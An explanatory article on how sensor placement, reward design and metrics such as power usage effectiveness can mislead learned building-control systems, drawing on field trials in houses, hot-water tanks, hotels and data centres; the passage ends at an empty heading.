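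Comparing the two installed sensors is cheaper but can only show that something is wrong. The building-software company CopperTree Analytics sells an automatic version of ASHRAE's check, described in its *Chilled Water System*. The default threshold is 1°C, so a disagreement of 2°F (1.1°C) would trigger a message that a supply temperature sensor is out of calibration, without identifying which one.

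The refrigerant's boiling temperature is a further clue, and ASHRAE includes it among the measurements for fault detection. The water leaving the evaporator is normally a little warmer than the refrigerant, by an amount that engineers can estimate from the chiller's load. An unexpected difference could come from an error in the chiller's sensor or from dirt on the heat-exchange surfaces, so it would be weaker evidence than a reference thermometer.

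Until someone took the measurement, the managers could have applied the 45°F limit to the chiller's setpoint as well as to the master reading. With one chiller running, the water would then have stayed within the limit unless both sensors read low. If the master sensor was correct, this precaution would have cooled the water to 43°F, and the plant would have lost the saving that BCOOLER had found.

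Repairing a sensor would also have required care, because BCOOLER had learned while the two sensors disagreed. If the chiller's sensor was the faulty one and a technician corrected it while the setpoint remained at 47°F, the chiller would have produced water at a true 47°F. A setting that had been harmless would then have caused a real violation until the controller adjusted.

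## One temperature sensor for a whole house or water tank

Luo and colleagues noticed that something was wrong in their plant because two thermometers measured the same stream of water. Many houses have one thermostat for all the rooms, and many hot-water tanks have one sensor halfway up. If the thermostat's reading differs from the temperature in a bedroom, or the tank sensor's from the temperature at the shower, the controller has no second reading to reveal the difference.

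### A month of learned control in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an RL controller in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The test compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the building to simulate the coming hours and picks the best plan. The detached 1920s house has 208 m² of floor space and a heat pump, with electric resistance heating as backup.

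Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead and sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The occupants had asked for 18°C from midnight to 6 am and 20°C at other times. Each controller's objective combined the cost of energy, the peak power and how many degrees the house was from the requested temperature. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model of the house beforehand and did not update it afterwards. The RL controller used a model with the same structure. It first learned to imitate the existing heating control from past records, then updated its model and the weights it gave to comfort and energy once a day.

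MPC ran in February and March 2023, interleaved with ordinary thermostat control, and RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The team discarded days with less than 20 hours of operation or with communication faults, which left 23 days each for MPC and RL and 65 for the thermostat. To correct for the weather, they fitted a line to daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each type of control and compared the slopes.

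| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saving, corrected for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first row run from about 4% to 31% for MPC and from 3% to 38% for RL, so it is unclear which saved more. The second row excludes the saving from keeping the house cooler. This lowers RL's figure from 21% to 8%, which suggests that more than half of its saving came from lower indoor temperatures.

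The team calculated the last row from the indoor temperature, using fixed assumptions about clothing and activity. Occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, which provided the only evidence on comfort that did not depend on a sensor. They did so three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when the setpoint and the indoor reading were both 18°C and matched the occupants' stated preference for that time.

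The cooler house is not evidence that the controller exploited its sensor, because the sensor recorded the low temperatures and the objective penalised them. The team set the weight on discomfort by hand and kept it fixed throughout the RL trial, whereas the MPC controller adjusted its own weight every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%.

### The thermostat that stopped early

The RL controller used a temperature sensor in the return-air duct, which carries air from the rooms back to the heat pump. The team chose this sensor for its higher resolution and because the mixed air represented the whole house better. But the thermostat switched the heating on and off using its own sensor in a different place, which reported temperature in coarser steps. The thermostat also let the temperature move through a small band before it switched.

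In a hypothetical example, the controller plans to raise the return air from 18.5 to 20°C in an hour and sends a setpoint of 20°C. After 40 minutes the air around the thermostat reaches 20°C and the heating stops, but the return air is only at 19.3°C. The heat pump has used less energy than planned, and the data now link an hour of planned heating to a rise of 0.8°C instead of the 1.5°C the model predicted.

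Mulayim and colleagues report that the thermostat often stopped the system early, so energy use fell below the controller's predictions and online learning received biased data, which can distort later updates. Some of the learned values were physically implausible. For example, the value for how much the sun warmed the house became negative, as if sunshine cooled it. The team says possible causes include the mismatch between planned and actual heating and a lack of deliberate variation in the controller's actions.

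They present the mismatch as a trade-off they accepted for better data, and nothing in their account suggests that the controller was exploiting it. The thermostat would have stopped early under any controller that sent it the same setpoints. The RL controller also gained nothing from the unplanned energy saving, because the daily update of its comfort and energy weights scored planned temperatures and power use. If the team had scored measured energy and the thermostat's own reading, early stopping would have looked like a saving with no loss of comfort. A controller could then have learned to choose setpoints that made the thermostat stop early more often.

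Such evidence is scarce. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier field trials of RL for heating or cooling homes, totalling 43 days.

### How much the thermostat's position matters

Several studies without RL controllers have measured how far one sensor's reading can differ from the conditions occupants experience. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) uses readings from individual rooms in 1,000 US houses. Where the thermostat used an average over several rooms, the coldest room was typically about 3°F (1.7°C) below that average and the warmest about 2.5°F (1.4°C) above it. The study also estimated that when a house cut back its heating or cooling to help the electricity grid, other rooms would typically stay comfortable for 70% more or 40% less time than the thermostat's room.

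The gap can also change with the season. In *Comfort control and improved thermostat location in conference rooms*, Ghanta, Kongoletos and Glicksman studied a room with a large external window. Their measurements, supplemented by simulation, showed a large difference between conditions at the wall thermostat and the average conditions around the occupants, and this difference varied over the year. A correction worked out in summer could therefore be wrong in winter.

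Part of the difference comes from what a thermostat senses. Borier (2019), in *Which sensor type at which location should offices with south orientated window*, studied a two-person office using simulations, climate-chamber experiments and energy calculations. People respond to the operative temperature, which in still air is roughly the average of the air temperature and the mean temperature of the surrounding surfaces. If the air is at 22°C and a cold window lowers the average surface temperature to 16°C, someone at the desk feels about 19°C. A thermostat that senses only air temperature would read 22°C even beside the desk.

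*Examining Different Placement Strategies for Indoor Environmental Quality Sensors in Office Environments* (2025) recommends putting a temperature sensor on the back of the chair, 0.7 m above the floor and 0.4 m from the occupant. In the study, the best position for an air-quality sensor was above the monitor, nearer to where the person breathes. A sensor on the chair picks up heat from the person's body, so its reading can change when the person leaves even if the room temperature does not.

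Sensor position also affects what a learning program can infer about comfort. In *Sensor Locations for Occupant Thermal Comfort State Prediction*, volunteers did office work and reported how comfortable they felt while the room temperature ranged from 19 to 29°C. The researchers trained a separate comfort model for each sensor location, then tested each model with data from the other locations. Changing the location raised or lowered accuracy by up to 7.2%. The effect is modest, but a controller that optimised such a model would choose the room's conditions as well as predict how people felt in them.

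The evidence on energy is weaker. In *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors*, cooling energy rose with the number of sensors, while heating energy changed by between −19% and +25%. These changes came from adding sensors rather than moving one. They still show why low energy use under a single thermostat can be misleading, because some of the apparent saving may be heating or cooling that other rooms needed and did not get. *Evaluation of thermostat location* compared ways of sharing sensors among five zones of a commercial building. Heating energy ranged from 52% below the baseline to 51% above it, and cooling energy from 12% below to 17% above, though these results probably came from simulations. Borier calculated energy use instead of metering it.

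### Cooling the sensor instead of the room

An air conditioner's cold air does not spread evenly, so it can cool a sensor more or less than the rest of the room. *Energy-Efficient Thermostats for Room-Level Air Conditioning* (2018) models a room as three regions, one of which receives the air conditioner's output directly.

Suppose a thermostat hangs in that region, and its reading is a fixed mixture of the room temperature, x, and the temperature of the supply air, s:

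y = 0.7x + 0.3s

If the controller has to keep the reading at or below 24°C, the warmest room that it can allow is

x = (24 − 0.3s) / 0.7

The room can reach 28.3°C when the supply air is at 14°C, but only 26.6°C when it is at 18°C. Making the supply air one degree colder lets the room get about 0.43°C warmer while the reading stays at 24°C.

A controller rewarded for saving energy has an incentive to choose the 14°C air, because it leaves the room warmer and less heat then flows in from outdoors. If it is 35°C outside, the temperature difference across the walls is 6.7 degrees with the colder supply air instead of 8.4 degrees with the warmer, so about 20% less heat comes through. The colder air also absorbs more heat per cubic metre before it reaches room temperature, so the fans need to move less than half as much air to remove the heat that comes through the walls.

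The compressor has to do more work to make colder air. If the rules of thumb for chilled water also held for supply air, making the air 4°C (7.2°F) colder would take 12% to 18% more electricity per unit of heat removed. With 20% less heat to remove, the compressor would still use roughly 6% to 11% less electricity, not counting the fans. Heat from people and computers does not depend on the room temperature, so in a crowded office the compressor's saving would shrink and could disappear.

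The controller's records would show that, at the same reading of 24, hours with colder supply air had used less energy.

The example simplifies considerably by assuming that the mixing share stays at 30%. The share depends on how fast the air leaves the outlet and where it travels, and the fans run much more slowly in the 14°C case. If the slower stream reduced the share to below about 20%, the room would have to be cooler than 26.6°C to keep the reading at 24°C, and the energy advantage of a warmer room would disappear. In a real room, an engineer would have to measure the share at several fan speeds.

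An ordinary thermostat loop with supply air fixed at 18°C would also leave the room at 26.6°C, because it passively follows a bad reading. Exploitation begins when the controller learns to lower the supply temperature and the room warms by a further 1.7 degrees. The controller in Indiana had direct control of only the thermostat setpoint, not the supply air.

Luo and colleagues, Mulayim and colleagues, and the field studies of hot-water tanks report no RL controller that learned to cool its own sensor. The locally cooled thermostat is therefore still a hypothetical example, although a trial that judged comfort by the same thermostat would have missed the behaviour.

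### Tanks in which the water forms layers

Hot water is lighter than cold, so it collects at the top of a storage tank, where the pipe to the taps usually begins. As people draw hot water, cold water enters at the bottom and the boundary between the two layers rises. A sensor halfway up shows almost no change in temperature until the boundary reaches it.

*Using Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of Domestic Hot Water Buffers* (De Somer, Soares and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this problem in six renovated Dutch houses, each with a 200-litre tank, a heat pump and solar panels. The controller was meant to heat water when the panels were producing electricity. Each tank had one temperature sensor, in the middle, and the team added data from a flow meter. Their model treats the tank as two layers, an upper one at the sensor's temperature and a lower one at the temperature of the incoming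 water. It locates the boundary between them from the volume of water drawn since the last full heating.

Suppose the tank starts full at 55°C, the incoming water is at 10°C and the household draws 80 litres. The boundary is still below the middle, so the sensor reads 55°C. But the tank now holds 120 litres at 55°C and 80 litres at 10°C, an average of 37°C. After another 30 litres, the boundary has passed the sensor and the reading falls towards 10°C, although 90 litres of hot water remain at the top. The sensor is correctly calibrated, but its reading is above the tank's average temperature at first and later falls below it.

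The two-layer model became less accurate as more water was drawn, so the team measured its error on an identical tank in a laboratory, with six sensors under the insulation. About once a day, a full heating cycle mixed the water and reset the estimate. From September 2016 to January 2017, the houses alternated weekly between RL and the ordinary thermostat. The share of solar output used to heat water rose from about 6% to 17%. This is evidence from real hardware that the controller shifted its heating to sunny hours, but it provides little information about the water at the taps.

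Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018) did check that water in *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, a study of 32 Dutch houses, again with 200-litre tanks and one sensor halfway up. They randomly assigned 19 houses to RL and 13 to a fixed rule that reheated the tank when the middle fell to 47.5°C. The RL controller learned a model of how the tank lost heat and used it to estimate how much hot water was left. Among houses with similar demand, those under RL used about 20% less energy.

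The learned controller sometimes let the mid-tank reading fall almost to 40°C, well below the team's comfort limit of 45°C. But in the five RL houses with an extra sensor at the tank outlet, which the controller never used, the outflow stayed above 45°C, with a median of about 53°C. The mid-tank reading alone would have wrongly suggested that the controller was saving energy by making the occupants less comfortable. This is the reverse of exploitation, because the reading worsened while the true condition remained acceptable.

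That result covers five of the 19 RL houses, one of them with unusually high demand. A backup rule also helped by forcing the tank to reheat when the estimated reserve ran low. In laboratory tests, the learned model was usually wrong by about 10 litres, and it did worst after large, sudden draws. The controller had no data on such states because the heat pump had always reheated the tank before it reached them. In the houses, the model's predictions differed from the mid-tank sensor's readings by less than half a degree, but this check could not confirm its predictions for the rest of the tank.

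### What the controller learns from more or fewer readings

In *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater*, Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015) examined how much temperature information a controller needs. They simulated a tank with temperature readings from 50 layers and used a neural network to compress the readings into fewer numbers for the controller. With 10 days of data, a controller that received three numbers did better than one that received 15. After 75 days, the one that received 15 did better because it had learned to use the extra detail. A controller that received a single number performed poorly however much data it had.

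The team then ran a real water heater in a laboratory for 40 days, with a computer-operated valve imitating a household's water use. The heater had eight temperature sensors, and the controller did best when it received all eight readings uncompressed. It cut electricity costs by 15% compared with an ordinary thermostat, or by 28% excluding the first ten days of trial and error.

These experiments varied the amount of information, not the position of a sensor. A single compressed number also differs from a single thermometer reading because it draws on all 50 layers. The simulation suggests that one number is too little to describe a layered tank, but De Somer and colleagues overcame much of the difficulty with a flow meter. Keeping track of past observations can also help. *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017) used a network that does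 this for a simulated water heater with no temperature sensors inside the tank, though it offers only qualitative results for that case.

The invented 200-litre tank shows the effect of sensor position more clearly. Suppose a controller is penalised whenever its one reading falls below 45°C. With the sensor at the bottom, the reading drops after the first few litres are drawn, and the controller learns to reheat a tank that is still almost full of hot water. With the sensor at the top, the reading stays at 55°C until the hot water has nearly run out, so the controller learns that it can wait without penalty and gets no warning before the shower turns cold. The top is the best position for measuring the water at the tap at that moment, but the worst for predicting what will come out ten minutes later.

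### Why a comfort reading misses Legionella

*Legionella* is a bacterium that causes a respiratory disease when people breathe in contaminated droplets, for example from a shower. It grows in water between 20 and 50°C, according to *Reinforcement learning for occupant-centric operation of residential energy system* (Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg, 2022). Water at 45°C is hot enough for a shower but still within that range. A controller can therefore satisfy every comfort limit while keeping the tank at temperatures where the bacteria multiply.

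Layering makes the problem worse because the top of the tank may be at 55°C while the water below warms slowly through the range in which the bacteria grow. Occupants notice a cold shower at once, but they can't detect bacteria at the tap. Conventional systems avoid the risk by keeping the tank above 60°C, which uses more energy. Any reward for saving energy therefore favours a cooler tank, and a comfort penalty starts to counter this only at 40 or 45°C.

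Heidari and colleagues' controller loses 12 points if the tank falls below 40°C, 10 if the room leaves the range from 20 to 24°C, and another 10 if the estimated concentration of *Legionella* exceeds 500,000 colony-forming units per litre. They tested it in simulation, using hot-water consumption they had measured in three Swiss houses. The highest estimated concentration was below a tenth of the limit in every house.

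In these tests, a model estimated the concentration of bacteria from temperature, and no one measured it directly. On real equipment, any error in the temperature reading would therefore carry over into the hygiene penalty. If the reading came from a sensor near the top of the tank, neither the comfort penalty nor the hygiene penalty would account for a lukewarm lower layer.

The comfort and energy results also call for caution. Heidari and colleagues write that no demand for water brought the tank below 40°C, yet their results table lists comfort violations of 1.7% to 8.1%, at average temperatures of 38 to 39°C. For the house simulated in July, the table gives an energy saving of 61.6% over a rule that held the tank at 50°C. A shorter version of the paper, *Reinforcement learning for the occupant centric operation of residential energy system* (2022), reports savings of 7% to 22% over the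 same rule. The energy reward also has a flaw unrelated to sensors. It penalises the absolute difference between the heat pump's power use and the solar panels' output, so on a sunny day the controller loses points for leaving the heat pump off, even if nobody needs the heat and the surplus could go to the grid.

Kazmi and colleagues took a simpler precaution. Their tanks heated to 65°C every two weeks to kill bacteria, and because this cycle affected health, the team did not let the RL controller change it. The controller could not skip the cycle to lower the energy bill, whatever its sensor read.

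Even an accurate temperature sensor in the tank does not measure the water in the pipes. ACR Journal's *Hygienic operation of heat pump domestic hot water systems* lists stagnant sections of pipe and poorly balanced circulation among the causes of *Legionella* risk, and gives about three litres as a common design limit for stagnant water. It also lists irregular heating driven by solar power. De Somer and colleagues rewarded their controller for heating when the sun shone, which may make heating less regular if the controller succeeds. A sensor halfway up the tank or at its outlet would not detect the effect in a little-used pipe to a spare bathroom.

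## Hotel cooling valves and a reward for using less energy

In their November 2026 preprint on cooling hotels, Ali and colleagues publish their reward formula and describe the configurations that failed. With this formula, a controller could learn the wrong behaviour even if every sensor were accurate.

In the hotels, chilled water runs through coils in large air-handling units, fresh-air units that treat outdoor air, and small fan-coil units. A valve on each coil sets how much water passes, and an ordinary feedback loop moves the valve. The learned policy is meant to replace that loop.

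### The four terms of the reward

For each unit and each five-minute step, the reward is

R = w_c · C + w_e · G − c_s · |a − a′| / Δ − w_v · a / 100

- C is the comfort term. It is 0 while the temperature is within 0.5°C of its setpoint, falls to −1 at an error of 2°C, and stays at −1 beyond that.
- G is the energy term. If the unit's energy use E is above a target T, then G = −α(E − T). If E is below the target, G = +β(T − E), which is a bonus for using less.
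- The third term charges for valve movement, where a is the new position in percent, a′ the previous one and Δ a fixed scale.
- The last term charges for having the valve open at all.

The version now installed, 7E, weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6. The factor α is 1.5, or 2.5 for air-handling units. The energy target is the 5th percentile of a unit's energy use while active, so roughly 95% of its past active operation would count as overuse. The reward for fan-coil units does not include energy.

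Ali and colleagues set β to zero so that the controller would get no bonus for using less energy than the target. They explain that with such a bonus, the controller would earn reward for a closed valve even as comfort collapsed.

### Why a closed valve could earn more

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Energy use runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most a unit can use, and the target is 0.5. Keeping the room at its setpoint takes 0.6. With the valve shut, the unit uses no energy and the room ends up more than 2°C too warm. The example uses the weights of 7E, with α = 1.5, and ignores the penalties for moving and opening the valve.

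| | Comfort term | Energy term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at setpoint, with or without bonus | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Valve shut, no bonus (β = 0) | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Valve shut, with bonus (β = 1.5) | −0.40 | +0.45 | +0.05 |

The bonus makes keeping the valve shut more rewarding than cooling the room, which would otherwise be the better choice. Keeping it shut earns even more at first, because the room takes time to warm up and the early steps earn the bonus with no comfort penalty.

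The cap on the comfort penalty matters as much as the bonus. A room 8°C too warm reduces the reward by 0.40, the same as a room 2°C too warm, so once the valve has been shut for a while, further warming adds no penalty. If the penalty were uncapped and reached −2 at an error of 4°C, a room that warm would reduce the reward by 0.80, which is more than the bonus.

Ali and colleagues report no run in which a policy learned to hold a valve shut, so the closed valve is a known flaw in the reward formula, not an observed behaviour. A policy could exploit this flaw even when sensor readings match the true conditions. The thermometer would correctly show a hot room and the meter would correctly show no energy use, much as the boat in Leike and colleagues' simulation really did cross the arrow. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this kind of error misweighting, in which the reward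 covers the right concerns but gets their relative importance wrong.

Setting β to zero does not always remove the problem. Suppose an air-handling unit needs 0.8 to keep its rooms at the setpoint on a very hot afternoon. With α = 2.5, the energy penalty is 0.6 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.40 penalty for letting the rooms overheat. Shutting the valve would then score better than full cooling. A partly open valve might score better than either. Whether any of this can happen under the hotel's real settings depends on how the energy reading is scaled. The penalty for an open valve also favours shutting it.

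Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, found an optimum of this kind without any bonus. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and scored controllers on energy use plus a weighted penalty for each degree outside the comfort range. At low weights, the best score came from not heating at all. Comfort violations then totalled 2,390 degree-hours over a two-week test, an average of about 7°C outside the range, compared with 59 degree-hours under an ordinary feedback controller. The fault lay in the scoring formula rather than the learning, since model predictive control also left the heating off at low weights.

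### A simulator built from the building's own records

Ali and colleagues had no physical model of the hotels and were not allowed to let an untrained policy experiment on them, so they trained their first version in a simulator made from the building management system's logs. To predict the effect of a valve position, the simulator looked up the seven most similar moments in the log and used the changes that had followed them.

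Predicting temperature from the log is difficult because the existing feedback loop opens a valve when the room is hot. Suppose that on sunny afternoons the loop holds the valve at 80%, and the room still warms by 0.1°C in five minutes because the sun brings in more heat than the coil removes. On mild mornings the valve sits at 20% and the temperature holds steady. A lookup for 80% returns mostly sunny afternoons and so predicts warming. The room would have warmed faster on those afternoons with the valve at 20%, but the log contains hardly any sunny afternoons at that setting.

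For some units, the hotel simulator reproduced this correlation between hot rooms and open valves instead of the effect of opening a valve. For most units, the valve position did not affect the prediction. The energy predictions followed the historical pattern whatever the policy did.

When the team tested the simulator, energy and valve opening moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, with a correlation of −0.19. In the raw data the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.97, so the lookup caused the reversal, not the meters or the valves. A policy trained on such a unit could have raised its reward by opening the valve, which would have reduced energy use in the simulator but not in the hotel.

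The team corrected this with an extra layer that constrained the sign of the relationship, so that opening a valve could not lower the predicted energy. In its simplest form, such a layer would be

E(a) = E_log + k · (a − a_log), with k ≥ 0

where E_log and a_log are the energy and valve position in the log and k is fitted to each unit. The correction also cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) sets a similar condition for temperature: more heating power must raise the predicted temperature of a zone at every later step.

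Independent simulations in *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) suggest that the hotel's difficulty is general. Wang ran pairs of building simulations that were identical except for the setpoint schedule, so any difference between the two runs was the effect of the control. For cooling in Phoenix, a conventional thermal model fitted to ordinary operating records predicted the direction of that effect correctly only 1% of the time. For heating in Chicago, it predicted the direction correctly 93% of the time. It also forecast temperature there with the lowest error of any model, but its error on the size of the effect was nearly twice that of Wang's own model. A model that forecasts temperature well may therefore still mispredict the effect of adjusting a valve.

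Wang's remedy combines a sign constraint with one to three days of experiments in which someone deliberately varies the controls. The constraint seems to have contributed less than the experiments. Wang's model predicted the direction of cooling effects correctly 96% of the time without the constraint and 95% with it, though the constraint did reduce the error in the size of those effects. Ali and colleagues could not run such experiments in the hotel. They used a sign constraint to set the direction in which energy use should change in their simulator, but they still had only the logs to estimate the size of the change.

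### Shadow mode on 104 units

The first version's best-known result is for one simulated unit. Comfort violations fell from 57.4% to 42.3%, and energy use was 90.2% of the simulated use under the historical commands. Given what the team later found out about the simulator, these figures are weak evidence of what would happen in a hotel room.

Neither version has controlled a valve yet. Since 19 September 2026, the frozen 7E policy has run in shadow mode on 104 units at one of the hotels, and the team confirmed that none of its commands reached the equipment. That hotel has 13 air-handling and fresh-air units, so at least 91 of the 104 must be fan-coil units, for which the reward ignores energy. 7E never trained on fan-coil units that report only a room temperature, and its commands for the fan-coil units tend to jump between the extremes of the valve's range.

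The commands rise with room temperature, with a correlation of 0.55. This rules out a policy that has the direction backwards, but an ordinary thermostat loop would also produce a positive correlation, and hot rooms with open valves are the same pattern that caused the simulator's error.

Shadow mode has already exposed a flaw in the training data. The fan was off in 23% of the fan-coil readings, but the historical records showed the fans as always on. Opening the valve does little for a room when no air is blowing over the coil. A policy trained without examples of this state could keep commanding more cooling without any effect.

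There is no energy result either. The energy reading is missing until someone repairs a meter, and the system passes it on as a blank. If it passed on a zero instead, the unit would appear to be well below its energy target. In the constructed example with the bonus, the controller would then earn 0.45 at every step, the same as with a shut valve. Setting β to zero would remove the bonus, but a zero reading would still remove the energy penalty.

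Ali and colleagues say they have not shown how the learned controller affects comfort or energy use in a real building. Their next step is a pilot that alternates days of learned and ordinary control, as Luo and colleagues did, and removes the learned controller from a unit if comfort violations become too frequent.

### Whether correcting the reward by hand is enough

The failed configurations show that many things besides the reward can go wrong. In run A, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator was not responding to the valve. In its successor, A′, the temperature was more than 2°C from the setpoint for between 11% and 51% of the steps. The comfort penalty is capped at that distance, so cooling the room slightly does not improve the reward, and the learning algorithm gets no signal to guide it back towards the setpoint.

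In a later run, the critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave an estimate of −34,000. If the penalty for each step is at most 1 point, a discount factor of 0.98 keeps the total from falling below −50, so the estimate was hundreds of times too large. The team limited the values that the policy could learn from and changed the weight on imitating recorded commands by a factor of about a hundred. Run A4 then passed the tests the team had set in advance. The second version replaced the simulator with recorded data, but its original specification failed too, and its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from those of the existing policy.

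Only the closed valve and the flat penalty in A′ were faults in the reward formula. Adjusting the weights could not have fixed a simulator that ignored the valve, and no run in that simulator could have shown whether the reward favoured closing it. The other failures were also visible as a flat reward, an impossible estimate or a large drift, whereas a controller exploiting a badly placed sensor might produce no such sign.

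Most designers nonetheless correct rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In buildings, a review cited by Liebeskind and colleagues covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested automated versions of this process on simulated robots, using language models to write and revise the rewards. Later rounds helped less, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. In two tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. There were only two raters, both authors of the study, but they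 could judge the movement from videos instead of relying on the score. The hotel pilot will need a similar independent check, such as guests' complaints or a thermometer that the controller does not use.

Making comfort a firm limit instead of a weighted cost avoids only some of the guesswork. When Liebeskind and colleagues told their learning controllers to allow no violations, the algorithm raised the weight on comfort to a preset maximum of 100 in every run, so by setting that maximum the designers had in effect chosen another weight. These controllers used about 30% more energy than those with the largest ordinary weight, 2, and still broke the limit at times. In the hotel, a firm limit would make shutting a valve much less rewarding, but it would still apply to the temperature reading.

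Another approach limits how far a policy can depart from existing operation, whatever the reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the policy that exploited the reward depended on situations that human drivers almost never create, such as cars stopped indefinitely on a motorway slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for entering situations that are rare under existing operation. Ali and colleagues' second version has a comparable penalty, based on the squared distance between a proposed valve position and the one 7E would choose. A departure of 30 percentage points is penalised nine times as heavily as a departure of 10, so a policy that suddenly began shutting valves would incur a large penalty wherever 7E would have opened them.

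Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee provides that protection only if the measured reward tracks the true one under the starting policy, here 7E. Nobody has been able to check this, because 7E came from the simulator and has never controlled a real valve. The hotel's ordinary feedback loop has at least cooled real rooms for the eighteen months covered by the records.

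## Data-centre cooling judged by power usage effectiveness

The hotel controller's energy term used a meter reading, which falls when a unit uses less energy. Data-centre operators usually judge their cooling by a ratio, power usage effectiveness, which can improve while the site uses more electricity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a facility draws divided by the power delivered to its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, each watt of computing comes with a quarter of a watt of overhead, most of it for cooling. The Green Grid, an industry group, began promoting the measure in 2007. *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* (Clement, Burdett and colleagues, 2022) reports that the worldwide average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.59 in 2020, and that some of the largest operators have reached 1.1.

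### Why warmer air can improve the ratio

Servers contain their own fans, which draw power from the same supply as the processors, so PUE counts fan power as computing. When warmer air enters a server, its fans speed up to keep the processors cool. In the following invented example, an operator lets the air get warmer to save on cooling:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, excluding fans | 950 kW | 950 kW |
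| Server fans | 50 kW | 100 kW |
| Facility overhead | 250 kW | 230 kW |
| Total | 1,250 kW | 1,280 kW |
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The site uses 30 kW more power to do the same computing, but its PUE improves. PUE = 1 + O/I, where I is the power used by the computing equipment and O is the overhead, so raising I while O stays fixed lowers the ratio. Even if the overhead had stayed at 250 kW, the extra fan power alone would have lowered PUE to 1.24. Counting the fans as overhead would correct this, because the ratio would then rise from 1.32 to 1.35 along with total power.

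If warmer air raises computing power by a fraction f, total power falls only if the overhead shrinks by more than f / (PUE − 1). In the example f is 5%, so the overhead had to fall by more than 20%, but it fell by only 8%. At a PUE of 1.59, a cut of about 8.5% would break even, while at a PUE of 1.1 the overhead would have to halve. The flaw therefore matters most at sites with very little overhead.

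The industry has known for years that warmer air can lower PUE while raising server power. AIwire (2012) described this effect in a Green Grid paper, and noted that the paper did not advise using it to manipulate the score. In an example from ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, an operator raises the inlet air from 79 to 84°F (26 to 29°C). Cooling energy falls by 10%, computing energy rises by 20%, and the site uses 8% more energy overall. If cooling is the only overhead, those figures imply that PUE improves from about 1.67 to 1.5.

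The ratio can also get worse when a data centre saves energy. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that cutting computing energy raises PUE if cooling energy stays the same. Suppose the operator in the example switches off idle servers that draw 100 kW, and the overhead remains at 250 kW. Total power falls to 1,150 kW, but PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.28. If a controller could switch servers on and off and was rewarded for low PUE, it would get a higher reward by leaving the idle ones running.

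### How much server power rises with temperature

Clement and colleagues put six configurations of slim rack servers, with models dating from 2012 to 2017, in a wind tunnel and ran a standard benchmark at inlet temperatures between 20 and 30°C. In the warmer air, some fans ran 25% to 50% faster. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so those fans would have used about 2 to 3.4 times as much power. Total server power rose by 2% to 6% at the highest temperatures, with no change in computing performance.

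The 5% rise in the invented example is therefore realistic, though towards the high end, and ENERGY STAR's 20% is well above anything Clement and colleagues measured. Results also depend on the equipment. One of the six configurations, rated for hotter rooms, barely changed its fan speed. Larger servers can move the same air with bigger, slower fans, so they are probably less sensitive than the slim models in the wind tunnel.

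The cooling system also affects whether warmer air raises total power. Clement and colleagues used their measurements to simulate warming a large data centre in London from 21.6°C to about 28°C. When refrigerant cooled the air directly, the extra server power often cancelled out the cooling savings. With water chillers, total energy always fell. Warming the air can therefore be a sound decision, but a better PUE is not evidence that total energy fell.

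The wind-tunnel servers used 2% to 4% less power when higher air pressure in front of them helped push air through. In a data centre, the room's own fans would have to supply that pressure, and their power counts as overhead. Shifting work from server fans to room fans can therefore save energy while making PUE worse. A controller rewarded on PUE could increase its reward by slowing the room fans and leaving the servers to pull in the air themselves.

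*Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies*, another wind-tunnel study, also found that a lower PUE can go with higher total power. The study applied its results theoretically to a data centre cooled by outside air, so it did not observe the effect at a working site.

Liquid cooling makes fans less important, but the problem remains. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) uses measurements from a server training a machine-learning model while liquid flowed through metal plates on its chips. The server's power rose by about 0.28% for each degree the coolant warmed, so warming it by 10°C would add nearly 3% to the computing load. This may be partly because hotter chips leak more current.

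### Learned controllers rewarded on total power

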